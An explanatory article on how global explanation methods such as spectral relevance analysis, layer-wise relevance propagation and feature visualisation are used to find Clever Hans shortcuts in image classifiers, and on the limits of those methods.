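# Global explanation methods for finding Clever Hans behaviour in neural networks, and their limits

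## What is Clever Hans behaviour, and what does a global explanation add to a heatmap?

A neural network shows Clever Hans behaviour when it makes correct predictions using a cue that is unrelated to the task but correlates with the right answer in the data. For example, *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) describes an image classifier that recognised horses by a source tag in the corner of the photograph. Such a classifier works well until somebody uses it on pictures without the tag. Researchers in explainable AI, the field that tries to show people how models work, have built many tools for finding such cues. The best known is the heatmap, which marks the parts of one picture that mattered for one prediction. Global explanation methods describe how a whole model, or one part of it, behaves across many pictures.

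### The horse and the name

Hans was a horse that the schoolteacher Wilhelm von Osten exhibited in Germany in the early 1900s. Hans tapped out the answers to sums with his hoof, and a commission that examined him in 1904 found no trickery. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then ran controlled tests and published the results in 1907.

Pfungst's *Clever Hans* describes a series of tests in which Hans had to tap out numbers that the people present either knew or did not know. He was right in 98 per cent of 42 tests when the questioner knew the number, and in 8 per cent of 49 tests when nobody did. In the addition tests, von Osten whispered one number into the horse's ear and Pfungst another, so that only Hans could have known the sum. Hans got 3 of 31 sums right, compared with 29 of 31 when the questioners knew the sum. Pfungst also fitted the horse with large blinders, and Hans gave correct answers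 89 per cent of the time when he could see the questioner and 6 per cent when he could not.

The cue was a movement of the head. After asking a question, the questioner bent forward a little to watch the hoof, and Hans began to tap. At the right number, the questioner unknowingly jerked their head slightly upward, and Hans stopped. Pfungst then made these movements on purpose. When he told Hans to tap 13 but stayed bent forward until the count reached 20, Hans tapped 20. When he asked for 3 plus 4 but did not move until the count reached 14, Hans tapped 14.

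Machine learning has the same problem whenever people take correct answers as proof of an ability. In *The "Horse" Inside*, Sturm (2016) uses "horse" to mean a system that appears to solve a problem but does not, a term he introduced in 2014. He examined a deep-learning system that sorted ballroom recordings into waltz, tango and other styles with very high accuracy, and asked what, if anything, it had learned about music. Lapuschkin and colleagues brought the name "Clever Hans" into research on explaining image classifiers. Other research communities study much the same failure as shortcut learning, simplicity bias or spurious correlation. Delzer and Bender (2026) say in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* that these communities cite one another too rarely.

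### Why test accuracy cannot expose a shortcut

The irrelevant cue itself, such as the tag, a background or a scanner mark, is called a shortcut. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) instead uses "shortcut" for the decision rule and calls the cue a "shortcut feature".

Developers normally judge a classifier by its accuracy on a test set drawn at random from the same collection as the training pictures. This helps them catch a network that has merely memorised its training data, but not one that relies on an accidental pattern in the collection, because the pattern appears in both the training and test sets.

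A hypothetical collection has 1,000 pictures, half of boats and half of cars. Most of the boat pictures come from a website that stamps a small tag on them. Network A recognises boats by the hull and gets one picture in twenty wrong. Network B outputs "boat" if the picture has a tag and "car" otherwise.

| Pictures | Boats (of these with tag) | Cars (of these with tag) | Accuracy of A (hull) | Accuracy of B (tag) |
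|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training set, 800 | 400 (380) | 400 (20) | 95% | 95% |
| Test set, 200 | 100 (95) | 100 (5) | 95% | 95% |
| Test set, every tag erased | 100 (0) | 100 (0) | 95% | 50% |
| Test set, tags swapped to the pictures that lacked them | 100 (5) | 100 (95) | 95% | 5% |

The two networks look the same on the ordinary test set. An auditor could tell them apart without editing any picture by counting errors on the 5 boats without a tag and the 5 cars with one, because B gets all ten wrong. But the auditor would first have to suspect the tag, and ten pictures is a small sample. Delzer and Bender found in their own experiments that when the validation data contain the same correlation as the training data, too few pictures break the pattern to choose reliably between models.

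Geirhos and colleagues gave a real network this defect by training it to tell stars from moons in pictures where the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons in the other two corners. It did well on new pictures with the same layout, but could only guess once the positions changed. Shape, position and the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller) would each have solved the original task, so testing on pictures from the same source cannot show which of these rules a network has learned. They also describe a less artificial case, a pneumonia classifier that did well on X-rays from the hospitals in its training data and surprisingly badly on those from new ones. It had learned to identify the hospital, for example from a metal token on the scan, and based its predictions largely on that hospital's rate of pneumonia.

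Testing on data from another source helps only if the new data lack the shortcut. An auditor who does not know what the shortcut is cannot be sure of that, which is why it is useful to examine the network's internals.

### How a heatmap comes about

A neural network computes its output in layers, each made of units. A unit is one neuron or channel, and it maps the input picture to a number called its activation. A channel applies the same filter all over the picture, so its activation is taken to be the mean or maximum of its responses. The activations of all the units in a layer form that layer's representation of the picture.

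Layer-wise relevance propagation, which Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, introduced, turns these numbers into a heatmap. It starts from the score f(x) that the network computes for a class, say "boat", on a picture x, and distributes that score backwards until it reaches the pixels. The amount that lands on a unit or a pixel is its relevance, R. Let zᵢⱼ be the input that unit i sends to unit j in the next layer, which is the activation of i times the weight of the connection. The simplest rule then splits the relevance of j among the units that feed it, in proportion to what each one sent, and adds up what every unit receives:

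Rᵢ = Σⱼ (zᵢⱼ / Σₖ zₖⱼ) · Rⱼ

In a toy example of these steps, a network has two input pixels and two hidden units. The pixel in the tag has value 1, and the pixel in the hull has value 2. Hidden unit 1 computes 3 × 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 4, and hidden unit 2 computes −1 × 1 + 1.5 × 2 = 2. The score for "boat" weights these outputs by 2 and 0.5, giving 2 × 4 + 0.5 × 2 = 9.

On the way back, hidden unit 1 receives 8 of the 9 points and hidden unit 2 receives 1. Three quarters of the input to hidden unit 1 came from the tag pixel, so 6 of its 8 points go to the tag and 2 to the hull. The input to hidden unit 2 was −1 from the tag and 3 from the hull, so its one point splits into −0.5 for the tag and 1.5 for the hull. The tag pixel ends with 5.5 points and the hull pixel with 3.5, which still add up to 9. A heatmap shows such scores as colours over the picture.

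Positive relevance counts as evidence for the class and negative relevance as evidence against it. Bach and colleagues gave a handwritten-digit network an image of a 2 and traced its score for "6" back to the image. The lower part of the 2 had positive relevance, since a 6 has ink there too, but the arc at the top had such strong negative relevance that the total was negative.

The pixel scores sum to the output by construction, but Bach and colleagues conclude that a correct sum makes a decomposition neither unique nor necessarily meaningful. In the toy network, giving each pixel 4.5 points would also add up to 9. Their counterexample is a rule that splits the score according to the absolute size of each input. Its scores sum correctly, but it treats every pixel as supporting the final prediction, even those that worked against it. The proportional rule also has to be modified for cases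 where the denominator is zero, so in practice there are several variants, which can produce different heatmaps for the same prediction.

### What one heatmap leaves open

A heatmap is a local explanation, which means it explains one prediction on one input. Even if a good heatmap highlights the tag, the auditor still does not know whether the network uses the tag on one boat in the collection or on nearly all of them. Bach and colleagues noticed on a few aeroplane pictures that the blue sky seemed to support the prediction, but this does not establish how often that happens.

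An auditor may need to inspect many heatmaps to find a rare shortcut. If a classifier uses a shortcut on 5 per cent of the pictures of a class, an auditor who inspects ten random heatmaps from that class has a 60 per cent chance of missing it. The auditor would need to inspect 59 heatmaps to bring that chance below 5 per cent, and a common type of image classifier has a thousand classes. The auditor also has to recognise the pattern on sight. Lapuschkin and colleagues say that having experts inspect single heatmaps is laborious and does not scale well.

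A second gap is that a heatmap shows which parts of an image mattered, but not what about them mattered. *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022) describes this as the difference between "where" and "what". In one example, a network correctly labels a picture as a northern flicker, a kind of woodpecker. The heatmap highlights the bird's head, above all a black eye and a red stripe, but doesn't show whether the colour or the shape of those parts mattered. For this network, the heatmaps highlighted the head or upper body of almost every bird, whatever the species. In another example, a network estimates people's ages, and three heatmaps all highlight the eyes. Closer analysis linked one prediction to large irises, another to the visible white of the eye and the third to wrinkles.

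If a heatmap highlights the grass under a cow, the network may have used the green colour, the outdoor setting or the shape of the legs against the ground. Only some of these would be shortcuts. The heatmap combines everything the network extracted from that patch, so an auditor has to interpret the highlight themselves.

A global explanation describes how a model, or a part of it, behaves across inputs. It can show how often a strategy occurs, or what a unit responds to in general. But Achtibat and colleagues point out that a catalogue of everything the units can detect does not show which units the network used on a given picture. They also found that the pictures that activate a unit most strongly are not always the ones where it is most useful to the prediction.

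### Encoding, contribution and reliance

An auditor who finds a unit that responds to a tag needs more evidence before reporting that the model uses the tag. The claims that the unit encodes the tag, that the unit contributes to a prediction, and that the model relies on the tag each need different evidence.

A unit encodes the tag if we can tell from its activation whether the tag is there. A convenient measure of this is the AUC, which here is the probability that the unit's activation is higher for a random picture with the tag than for a random picture without it. An AUC of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is chance.

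A unit contributes to a class when its activity raises or lowers that class's score, and relevance is one way of measuring this contribution. In the toy network, hidden unit 2 was half as active as hidden unit 1 but had an eighth of the relevance, because its weight to the output was smaller.

A model relies on the tag if its prediction changes when only the tag changes. Pfungst's blinders and deliberate head movements tested for reliance, as do the edited test sets in the table above.

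A model can encode a cue without relying on it. For example, the last hidden layer of Network A, which classifies by the hull, might contain a unit that is active on every picture with a tag and on no others, so its AUC for the tag is 1. If the output layer gives this unit a weight of zero and no other unit responds to the tag, erasing the tag changes no prediction. An auditor who looked only at a visualization of that unit would wrongly conclude that Network A relies on the tag.

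A trained network can encode information that it does not use for its predictions. *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in image-based models for disease detection* (2021) deals with networks whose last hidden layer may encode a patient's protected characteristics, and warns that finding this information there is not enough to show that the prediction layer uses it. The experiments in *What shapes feature representations?* (2020) suggest why such unused information should be common. Training suppressed features that the network did not use for classification, sometimes even features that predicted the label perfectly, but in many cases they could still be partly decoded from the activations.

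A feature can also contribute to a score without the network relying on it for its answer. Suppose a network's score for "boat" is the larger of two activations, 5.0 from a tag unit and 4.9 from a hull unit. The tag unit alone sets the score, so an explanation that follows the computation will give it all the relevance. If the tag is erased, the score drops to 4.9 and the answer stays "boat". The explanation correctly describes how the network computed the score, but it doesn't show how little would change without the tag.

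Changing only the cue is hard, as the tests on Hans showed. Before the large blinders, von Osten supplied small ones, and in 39 of 108 tests nobody could be sure whether Hans had seen the questioner. Hans answered 72 per cent of those 39 correctly. Von Osten counted them as tests without sight, which made it seem that the horse needed no visual signs.

Most global methods give evidence of encoding or contribution, and an auditor has to establish reliance separately. Delzer and Bender classify several of the families of methods below as global, and place heatmap clustering between local and global explanation.

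| Family | What it produces | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Clustering of heatmaps | Groups of similar heatmaps from a whole dataset | Which strategies does the model use for a class, and how often? |
| Activation maximisation, including feature visualisation | Inputs that make a unit respond most strongly, either found in a dataset or, in feature visualisation, synthesised by optimisation | What does this unit respond to? |
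| Maps and labels for whole layers | All units of a layer, sorted by similarity or matched with named concepts | Which of thousands of units deserve a closer look? |
| Concept-wise relevance | Units ranked by their relevance to a prediction, with example pictures for each | Which units does the prediction of this class use? |
| Concept directions and sparse autoencoders | A direction in a layer's activation space that stands for a property, or a large learned set of features of which few are active at once | Where is a cue that no single unit encodes? |

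## How can thousands of heatmaps be sorted into a model's strategies?

Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy), which Lapuschkin and colleagues introduced in 2019, automatically groups similar heatmaps so that an auditor can look through a few groups instead of every heatmap. If a classifier recognises some boats by the hull and others by a tag in the corner of the image, the heatmaps should show two patterns, which a clustering algorithm can separate without any information about hulls or tags.

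### From heatmaps to clusters

The auditor picks a class, computes a heatmap for every picture in it and shrinks the heatmaps to one size. Shrinking speeds up the later steps and makes heatmaps comparable when the original pictures differ in shape. Lapuschkin and colleagues laid a 20 × 20 grid over each heatmap and added up the relevance in each cell. Grids from 5 × 5 to 50 × 50 gave similar results.

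The next step is to build a similarity graph, in which each heatmap is a point and the weight wᵢⱼ of the line between heatmaps i and j measures how similar they are. In the original experiments, the weight was 1 if either heatmap was among the other's k nearest neighbours and 0 if not, where k was the logarithm of the number of pictures.

The algorithm then computes the graph Laplacian, the matrix L = D − W. W contains all the weights, and D is a diagonal matrix with the sum of each heatmap's weights. An eigenvector x of L assigns one number to each heatmap, and if we scale it to length 1, its eigenvalue is

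λ = Σ wᵢⱼ (xᵢ − xⱼ)²

where the sum runs over all pairs of heatmaps. The eigenvalue is small when similar heatmaps receive similar numbers. Giving every heatmap the same number makes λ equal to 0, which is why the smallest eigenvalue is always 0. If a second eigenvalue is also close to 0, there is a way to split the heatmaps into two groups with little similarity between them.

Suppose there are four heatmaps. Heatmaps 1 and 2 highlight the hull of a boat, and heatmaps 3 and 4 highlight a tag. The similarity is 1 within each pair and 0.1 between heatmaps from different pairs. Each heatmap's similarities to the other three add up to 1.2, so L has 1.2 on its diagonal, −1 for the two similar pairs and −0.1 everywhere else.

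| Numbers for heatmaps 1 to 4 (before scaling) | What they separate | Eigenvalue |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | Nothing | 0 |
| 1, 1, −1, −1 | Hull from tag | 0.4 |
| 1, −1, 0, 0 | Heatmap 1 from heatmap 2 | 2.2 |
| 0, 0, 1, −1 | Heatmap 3 from heatmap 4 | 2.2 |

Separating hull from tag cuts four weak lines, while separating heatmap 1 from heatmap 2 cuts a strong one. The eigenvalues therefore jump from 0.4 to 2.2 after the second one. This jump is called the eigengap, and its position suggests two strategies. If the similarity across pairs were 0, the eigenvalues would be 0, 0, 2 and 2. If it were 0.8, they would be 0, 3.2, 3.6 and 3.6, and the largest gap would come after the first eigenvalue, which would suggest one cluster.

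Real heatmaps rarely separate so cleanly, so the auditor looks for a gap after the first few small eigenvalues and runs a clustering algorithm, such as k-means, on the corresponding eigenvectors to assign each heatmap to a cluster. Lapuschkin and colleagues also plotted the heatmaps with t-SNE, an algorithm meant to place similar items close together in two dimensions, although such plots can distort distances. Finally, a person has to look at heatmaps and pictures from each cluster and work out what they have in common.

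### The horse tag and the blue border

Lapuschkin and colleagues applied SpRAy to PASCAL VOC 2007, a benchmark of 9,963 photographs with 20 object classes. They compared a deep neural network already trained on the much larger ImageNet collection with a Fisher vector classifier, an older type of model that computes statistics of small patches in different areas of the picture and feeds them to a linear classifier. It was the Fisher vector classifier that relied on the famous horse tag, so strictly speaking that example isn't a case of a neural network showing Clever Hans behaviour.

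The two classifiers did about equally well on horses, with an average precision of 80.5 per cent for the Fisher vector classifier and 81.6 per cent for the network. Their heatmaps differed. The eigenvalues for the Fisher vector classifier had gaps after the third and fourth, and the clusters corresponded to four strategies:

- a horse with a rider
- a source tag in portrait-format pictures
- a source tag in landscape-format pictures
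- hurdles and other surroundings of a riding competition

About a fifth of the horse pictures had the tag, and these came from the same online horse photo collection. When the researchers clustered either the network's heatmaps or the photographs themselves, the largest gap came after the first eigenvalue. The photographs alone therefore did not fall into these groups, and clustering them would probably not have drawn attention to the tag.

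Editing the pictures confirmed that the Fisher vector classifier relied on the tag. When the researchers removed the tag from a horse picture, the classifier no longer recognised it, and when they added the tag to a picture of a sports car on a meadow, it predicted "horse". Removing the tag from the horse picture hardly changed the network's prediction.

People had already found the horse tag by looking at individual heatmaps, so this was a test on a known case. Better evidence for SpRAy is that it found a shortcut in the neural network that the same researchers had missed when they inspected heatmaps from all 20 classes by hand. The eigenvalues for "aeroplane" had unusually large gaps between them, and one small cluster contained heatmaps with high relevance along the top and bottom edges of the image.

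The cause was the way the software prepared photographs for classification. The network accepts only square pictures, so the software filled the empty space around a rectangular photograph by repeating its border pixels. For aeroplanes, this usually produced plain blue stripes above and below the photograph, which the network had learned to treat as evidence for an aeroplane.

To check this, Lapuschkin and colleagues filled the space in other ways. On aeroplane pictures, random noise lowered the average aeroplane score the most, and a random plain colour lowered it less. On pictures of other objects, a plain sky-blue border raised the aeroplane score, more so at the top and bottom than at the sides, so the border affects the score. The researchers measured average changes in score rather than how many answers changed, and they thought that the network did not depend mainly on the border to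 recognise aeroplanes.

A cluster also doesn't necessarily represent a shortcut. When the researchers ran SpRAy on a network playing Breakout, a video game in which a ball knocks bricks out of a wall, the heatmaps clustered by phase of play. One cluster came from the early game, when the wall was mostly intact, and another from the end, when the network had dug a tunnel and was bouncing the ball above the wall.

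### Ranking a thousand classes

An auditor can compare the eigenvalues of 20 classes by eye, but ImageNet's thousand classes are too many. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (Anders, Weber et al., 2020) extended SpRAy to rank the classes automatically, so the auditor can start with the most suspicious ones.

The ranking uses the spectral embedding, which describes each heatmap by its entries in the most important eigenvectors. The algorithm splits this embedding into clusters in several ways, for example by varying the number of clusters. For each split, it compares the distance between clusters with the spread within them, a criterion from Fisher discriminant analysis, a classical statistical method. A class's score, τ, is the average over all the splits, so the auditor doesn't have to choose the number of clusters for each class in advance.

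In a simplified version with one dimension and one split, the separation is the sum of the squared distances between the cluster means and the overall mean, divided by the sum of the squared distances between the points and their own cluster mean. Suppose four heatmaps of class P have the values 0, 0.2, 1.0 and 1.2, and four of class Q have 0, 0.4, 0.6 and 1.0. If the first two values in each class form one cluster and the last two form another, the separation is 0.5 / 0.04 = 12.5 for P and 0.18 / 0.16 ≈ 1.1 for Q, so the auditor would look at P first.

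Anders and colleagues treat a high τ as a sign that a class may contain an artefact. But τ would also rise if a classifier had two good strategies for a class, such as recognising aeroplanes in flight by their wings and parked ones by their wheels. A shortcut that the classifier uses on every picture of a class might not raise τ at all, since all the heatmaps would look alike. The Fisher vector classifier came close to this with boats, recognising nearly all of them by the water. Its heatmaps formed one main group with one or two smaller, weakly connected ones.

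Anders and colleagues also compute the t-SNE plots from the spectral embedding, rather than from the similarity graph as the original SpRAy did. Because the clustering algorithm works on the same embedding, the groups in the plots correspond more closely to the clusters.

### Cues that move

Comparing heatmaps cell by cell works best when the shortcut is always in the same place. Suppose a tag puts one unit of relevance into a single cell and the rest of the heatmap is empty. The Euclidean distance between two such heatmaps is 0 if the tag is in the same cell and √2 if it is in different cells, but the distance from either one to an empty heatmap is only 1. A heatmap with a tag at the top left is therefore closer to one with no tag than to one with a tag at the bottom right.

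The horse tag is a mild example of this problem. This one shortcut produced two clusters, probably because the tag ended up in different positions in portrait and landscape pictures once their heatmaps were made the same shape. An auditor can easily merge two clusters after looking at them. If a tag could appear anywhere, its heatmaps might be too scattered to form a cluster.

One remedy is to cluster the relevance of units inside the network instead of pixels. A unit that detects the tag can receive relevance wherever the tag is. This also helps to separate cues that overlap, such as an image's colour cast and the shape of an object, which a pixel heatmap cannot do. Delzer and Bender used this version in their test of SpRAy and found that the choice of layer affected the results more than any other setting. An intermediate layer worked best for background brightness, a simple cue, and layers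 near the output usually worked best for the others. They had to find the right layer by trial and error.

### How well does SpRAy recover a known shortcut?

Delzer and Bender trained networks on five collections of pictures, each with two classes and a known shortcut. For four of the collections, they built datasets of 1,000 pictures in two versions. In the symmetric version, 98 per cent of one class had one value of the shortcut, such as a faint watermark, and 98 per cent of the other class had the opposite value, such as a bold one, which left 10 exceptions in each class. In the asymmetric version, one class was split evenly between the two values and the other had 10 exceptions. They used the fifth collection, microscope pictures of ovarian follicles, as it was.

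They then used SpRAy to split each class into two groups according to the shortcut, and measured the share of pictures in each group that belonged there. The table gives the lowest and highest of these shares.

| Task | Shortcut | Symmetric version | Asymmetric version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squares: is a small square dark or bright? | Brightness of the background | 81.8–100% | 98.4–100% |
| CelebA Smiling: is the person smiling? | Opacity of a watermark | 20.0–99.4% | No usable groups |
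| CelebA Blond: is the person blond? | Gender | No usable groups | No usable groups |
| Camelyon17: does the tissue contain cancer? | Colour cast from the hospital's equipment | 72.7–99.6%, for one class only | 64.5–99.8% |
| Follicles: how mature is the follicle? | Size of the follicle | 63.4–96.5% (original data) | – |

The high numbers are less impressive than they seem, because if 98 per cent of a class has a faint watermark, labelling every picture "faint" will be right 98 per cent of the time. The small groups are a harder test. For faces that were not smiling, SpRAy produced a group of 30 pictures that supposedly had a bold watermark. Only 6 of them did, and the other 4 pictures that did have one ended up in the other group.

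Delzer and Bender had expected better results with the watermark because it resembles the horse tag. One difference is that every face had a watermark of varying opacity, while only some horse images had the tag. They also suspect that ten faces are too few and too varied to form a recognisable pattern.

SpRAy may also have failed because some networks did not use the shortcut much, which would leave little to find in their heatmaps. This may have played a part in the Blond task, where accuracy averaged over the four combinations of class and gender was still 72.7 per cent in the symmetric version. It cannot explain why SpRAy gave no usable groups on the asymmetric Smiling data. The network there was right on only 1 per cent of the test pictures in its worst group, so it clearly relied on the watermark.

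In some cases SpRAy found a different pattern from the one the researchers were looking for. A few of the tissue pictures had a black bar across part of the image, and in the symmetric dataset all of them belonged to the same class. The heatmaps grouped by the bar rather than the colour cast. In the Blond task, they often grouped by the colour of the background. Delzer and Bender count these results as failures because they needed labels for the known shortcut, which several methods for correcting a network require. An auditor with no particular shortcut in mind might be glad to learn about the black bar, but would have to keep searching to find the colour cast.

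The test also relied heavily on human judgement. Automatic clustering almost never gave usable groups, so the researchers drew the boundaries by hand on two-dimensional plots. They made many plots with different settings and already knew which shortcut they were looking for. They doubt that someone who didn't know it could have got the same results. Heatmap clarity did not reliably predict cluster quality either, as some clear heatmaps of faces gave poor clusters and some messy heatmaps of squares gave excellent ones.

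### Adding up relevance over named parts

An auditor can also summarise many heatmaps by dividing each picture into named segments, such as boat, water and sky, and tabulating the average relevance of each segment. A segmentation model can supply the names. The auditor then reads a list of words and numbers for each class instead of interpreting clusters. This also works when a cue's position varies between pictures, because the table groups relevance by segment name regardless of location.

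Lapuschkin and colleagues made two simple measurements of this type. For PASCAL VOC, they divided the average positive relevance of pixels outside the object's bounding box by the average inside it. The ratio was high for the Fisher vector classifier on boats and aeroplanes, which fits its use of water and sky. In Breakout, they measured the relevance of the ball, the paddle and the tunnel at 200 stages of training in each of six networks. The ball became important first and the paddle soon afterwards. The tunnel became important after about 50 rounds of training, as the networks learned to dig through the wall.

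Averages can hide a shortcut that affects only some of the pictures. In a hypothetical class of 100 boat pictures, 20 have a tag that receives 70 per cent of the relevance, with 20 per cent on the hull and 10 per cent on the water. In the other 80, the hull receives 70 per cent and the water 30 per cent. A segment table would show averages of 60 per cent for the hull, 26 per cent for the water and 14 per cent for the tag, which doesn't look alarming. SpRAy would probably put the 20 tagged pictures in their own cluster. If the segmentation model has no category for tags and counts them as water, the table will show 40 per cent for water and no tag.

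The aeroplane border is a real example. The neural network's ratio of relevance outside the box to relevance inside it was low for aeroplanes, so by this measure the network seemed to concentrate on the object. The researchers found the blue border through the clusters.

### When the heatmaps are wrong

SpRAy and segment tables both use heatmaps as input, so any fault in the heatmaps carries over to them. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) tested whether a heatmap highlights a watermark because the network has learned to use it or simply because it stands out.

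Networks were trained to tell cats from dogs on three versions of the same 9,600 photographs. In the confounded version, 80 per cent of the dog photographs and 20 per cent of the cat photographs had a translucent watermark. In the balanced version, half of each class had it, so it gave no information about the animal. The third version had no watermarks. For each version, networks were trained from five random starting points on each of five random splits of the data.

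The networks trained on confounded pictures used the watermark. Their AUC for telling dogs from cats was 0.92 on confounded test pictures and 0.79 on balanced ones. The networks trained on balanced pictures had an AUC of about 0.89 on both.

Clark and colleagues then made two copies of every test picture, one with the watermark and one without, and computed heatmaps with five methods, including two variants of layer-wise relevance propagation. They divided the average importance of the pixels in the watermark's area by the average over the whole picture, almost the same measure Lapuschkin and colleagues used for Breakout. The ratio was about 1 without the watermark, and adding it raised the ratio to about 2 for all three types of network, even the type trained without watermarks.

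The presence of a watermark in the test picture explained 45 to 67 per cent of the variation in this ratio, depending on the method. The type of training, confounded or balanced, explained at most 3 per cent. The difference between confounded and balanced networks was in the expected direction and statistically reliable, but far too small for an auditor to use. Networks that had never seen a watermark gave it more importance on average than networks that relied on it.

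A simple edge-detection filter, which uses no neural network, also highlighted the watermarks. The researchers then reversed the colour code, so that high numbers stood for dark pixels instead of bright ones. Networks trained on these pictures were about as accurate as before, but one of the two variants of layer-wise relevance propagation now assigned less importance to the watermarked area than to the same area without a watermark. This suggests that some heatmaps depend heavily on how pixel brightness is encoded.

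Clark and colleagues did not test SpRAy, but their results suggest that it might produce a "watermark" cluster for a network that has learned nothing from watermarks. Clustering picks up differences between the heatmaps of one network, and in every network they trained, the heatmaps differed greatly depending on whether the image had a watermark. A segment table could give the watermark a high score for the same reason.

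The finding may not apply directly to SpRAy. The researchers took the absolute value of every pixel's score, so positive and negative relevance both counted as importance. Lapuschkin and colleagues added up relevance with its sign, so opposite scores within a cell would partly cancel out. A network may also have to process an uninformative watermark in order to subtract it and recognise the animal underneath. The heatmap would then correctly show that the watermark contributes, but the auditor would be wrong to call it a shortcut. This cannot be the main explanation for the finding, though, because the networks that had never seen a watermark had no chance to learn such a correction.

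The heatmaps of the horse pictures are not a clear counterexample. Those of the Fisher vector classifier highlighted the tag and those of the neural network did not, but the models were very different and the researchers used different rules to compute their heatmaps. The comparison therefore doesn't show that the difference came from what the models had learned. Removing the tag gave stronger evidence, because it changed the Fisher vector classifier's answer and left the network's almost unchanged.

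## How is a picture made of what one unit responds to?

Activation maximisation uses photographs or synthetic images that make one unit respond most strongly, rather than heatmaps. A person looks at these images and works out what they have in common. The unit can be anywhere in the network, from a channel in an early layer to the output score for a class.

### Photographs from a dataset

The simplest method runs every picture in a dataset through the network and shows the few that activate the unit most. *DORA* (Bykov, Deb and colleagues, 2022), which uses such pictures to compare units, gives an example of how this can mislead. In ResNet18, a classifier trained on ImageNet, the validation picture with the highest score on the "Siberian husky" output unit belonged to a different class, "dog sled", and pictures with several dogs got extremely high scores. An auditor who saw only the top picture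 might think the unit detects sleds or teams of dogs.

Bykov and colleagues split the dataset into n separate blocks of d pictures and take the picture with the highest activation from each block. With d = 1 this gives the whole dataset, and with a single block it gives only the top picture. For the husky score they used 100 blocks of 500, so the picture taken from each block is on average in about the top 0.2 per cent of all pictures. The validation set has 50 pictures of each class, so if the blocks are random, only about 40 of them will contain a dog sled. Dog sleds can therefore make up at most about 40 of the 100 pictures taken, whereas they could fill a plain list of the top 40.

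The husky score was also high for pictures with a snowy background, which Bykov and colleagues call a potential spurious correlation. The photographs aren't enough to tell whether it is one, because huskies, sled teams and snow often appear together, and the dogs alone might explain the high scores.

### Starting from noise

Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, argue that optimising an image can separate what causes a unit to respond from what merely accompanies the cause. The algorithm starts with an image x of random noise. It computes the gradient of the unit's activation f(x), which tells how much the activation would rise if each pixel became slightly brighter. Then it changes the image by a small step in that direction, with step size η, and repeats:

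x ← x + η · ∂f(x)/∂x

The network's weights stay fixed while the pixels change. In the toy network from the first section, hidden unit 1 computes 3 × tag + 0.5 × hull, so its gradient is 3 for the tag pixel and 0.5 for the hull pixel. If both pixels start at 0, ten gradient steps of size 0.01 bring the tag to 0.3 and the hull to 0.05. The resulting image is mostly tag, no matter how often tags and hulls appear together in the dataset. In a real network, the gradient changes from step to step, and different starting noise can lead to different images.

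When the algorithm adjusts the pixels directly, it usually produces fine, meaningless noise that activates the unit strongly. Olah and colleagues do not fully understand why. One cause seems to be that many networks shrink the image between layers by skipping positions or pooling neighbouring values, which leaves a checkerboard pattern in the gradient.

Olah and colleagues' main remedy is to describe the image as a sum of waves, its Fourier representation, and adjust the waves instead of the pixels. Photographs contain much more of the broad waves, which vary slowly across the picture, than of the fine waves, which alternate from pixel to pixel. The method therefore scales the waves so that a step along a fine wave changes the pixels much less than a step along a broad one.

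Two pixels, a and b, show the effect. Let m be their shared brightness and let h control the difference between them, so that a = m + 0.1h and b = m − 0.1h. Suppose the gradient is 1 for a and −0.8 for b. Leaving out the factor η, a step in pixel space brightens a by 1 and darkens b by 0.8, which starts a checkerboard pattern. In the new coordinates, the gradient is 1 − 0.8 = 0.2 for m and 0.1 × (1 + 0.8) = 0.18 for h. A step in these coordinates brightens a by 0.218 and b by 0.182, so the two pixels stay similar.

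The checkerboard is still a possible solution because h can build up over many steps. Olah and colleagues could not tell whether the new coordinates only speed up the search or also change which images it finds.

Before each step, Olah and colleagues also randomly shift the image by up to 16 pixels, scale it by up to 5 per cent, rotate it by up to 5 degrees, and shift it again by up to 8 pixels. A noise pattern that works only when every pixel is exactly in place no longer activates the unit reliably, whereas a dog's ear still does. Other researchers subtract a penalty for differences between neighbouring pixels, or blur the image at every step, which removes noise but also weakens real edges. Olah and colleagues review such penalties, but made most of their own images with the Fourier coordinates and random transformations, in 2,560 steps.

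A single synthetic image can mislead in the same way as a single photograph. The image for one unit seemed to show the top of a dog's head. Olah and colleagues then optimised several images together, adding a term that favours differences between them. Some of the new images had no eyes, but they all had the texture of fur. The photographs that activated the unit were consistent with a response to fur texture, and one showed a spoon with a colour and texture like dog fur. Another unit responded to cats, foxes and cars, so no single picture could describe it.

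### A concept missing from the dataset

The photographs that activate a unit most can only show concepts present in the dataset they come from. Bykov and colleagues illustrate this with unit 744 in the last convolutional layer of a CLIP network, which learned to match pictures with captions from an undisclosed collection. The unit's synthetic image shows a Star Wars theme. ImageNet has no Star Wars pictures, so the ImageNet photographs that activate the unit most suggest a different concept. An auditor could not tell from these photographs that the Star Wars concept was missing, because some photographs always rank highest even when none of them show the unit's concept.

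The same could happen with a shortcut. If an auditor has only test pictures without the tag found in the training pictures, the top photographs for the unit that responds to the tag will show whatever else activates it a little.

### How much do people learn from the images?

In experiments, natural images have been at least as useful as synthetic ones for helping people predict how a unit responds to ordinary photographs. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, showed participants reference images for a channel of GoogLeNet, an ImageNet classifier. These were either photographs or synthetic images made with the method of Olah and colleagues. Participants then chose which of two new photographs activated the channel strongly. In the main version, they saw nine reference images that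 activated the channel strongly and nine that activated it least.

This task has a weakness for studying shortcuts, because a participant who matches snow with snow may get the right answer even if the channel responds to dogs. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, used a task that depends more on knowing what causes the unit to activate. They made two versions of a photograph, each with a square patch covering a different place, and asked participants which version activated the unit more.

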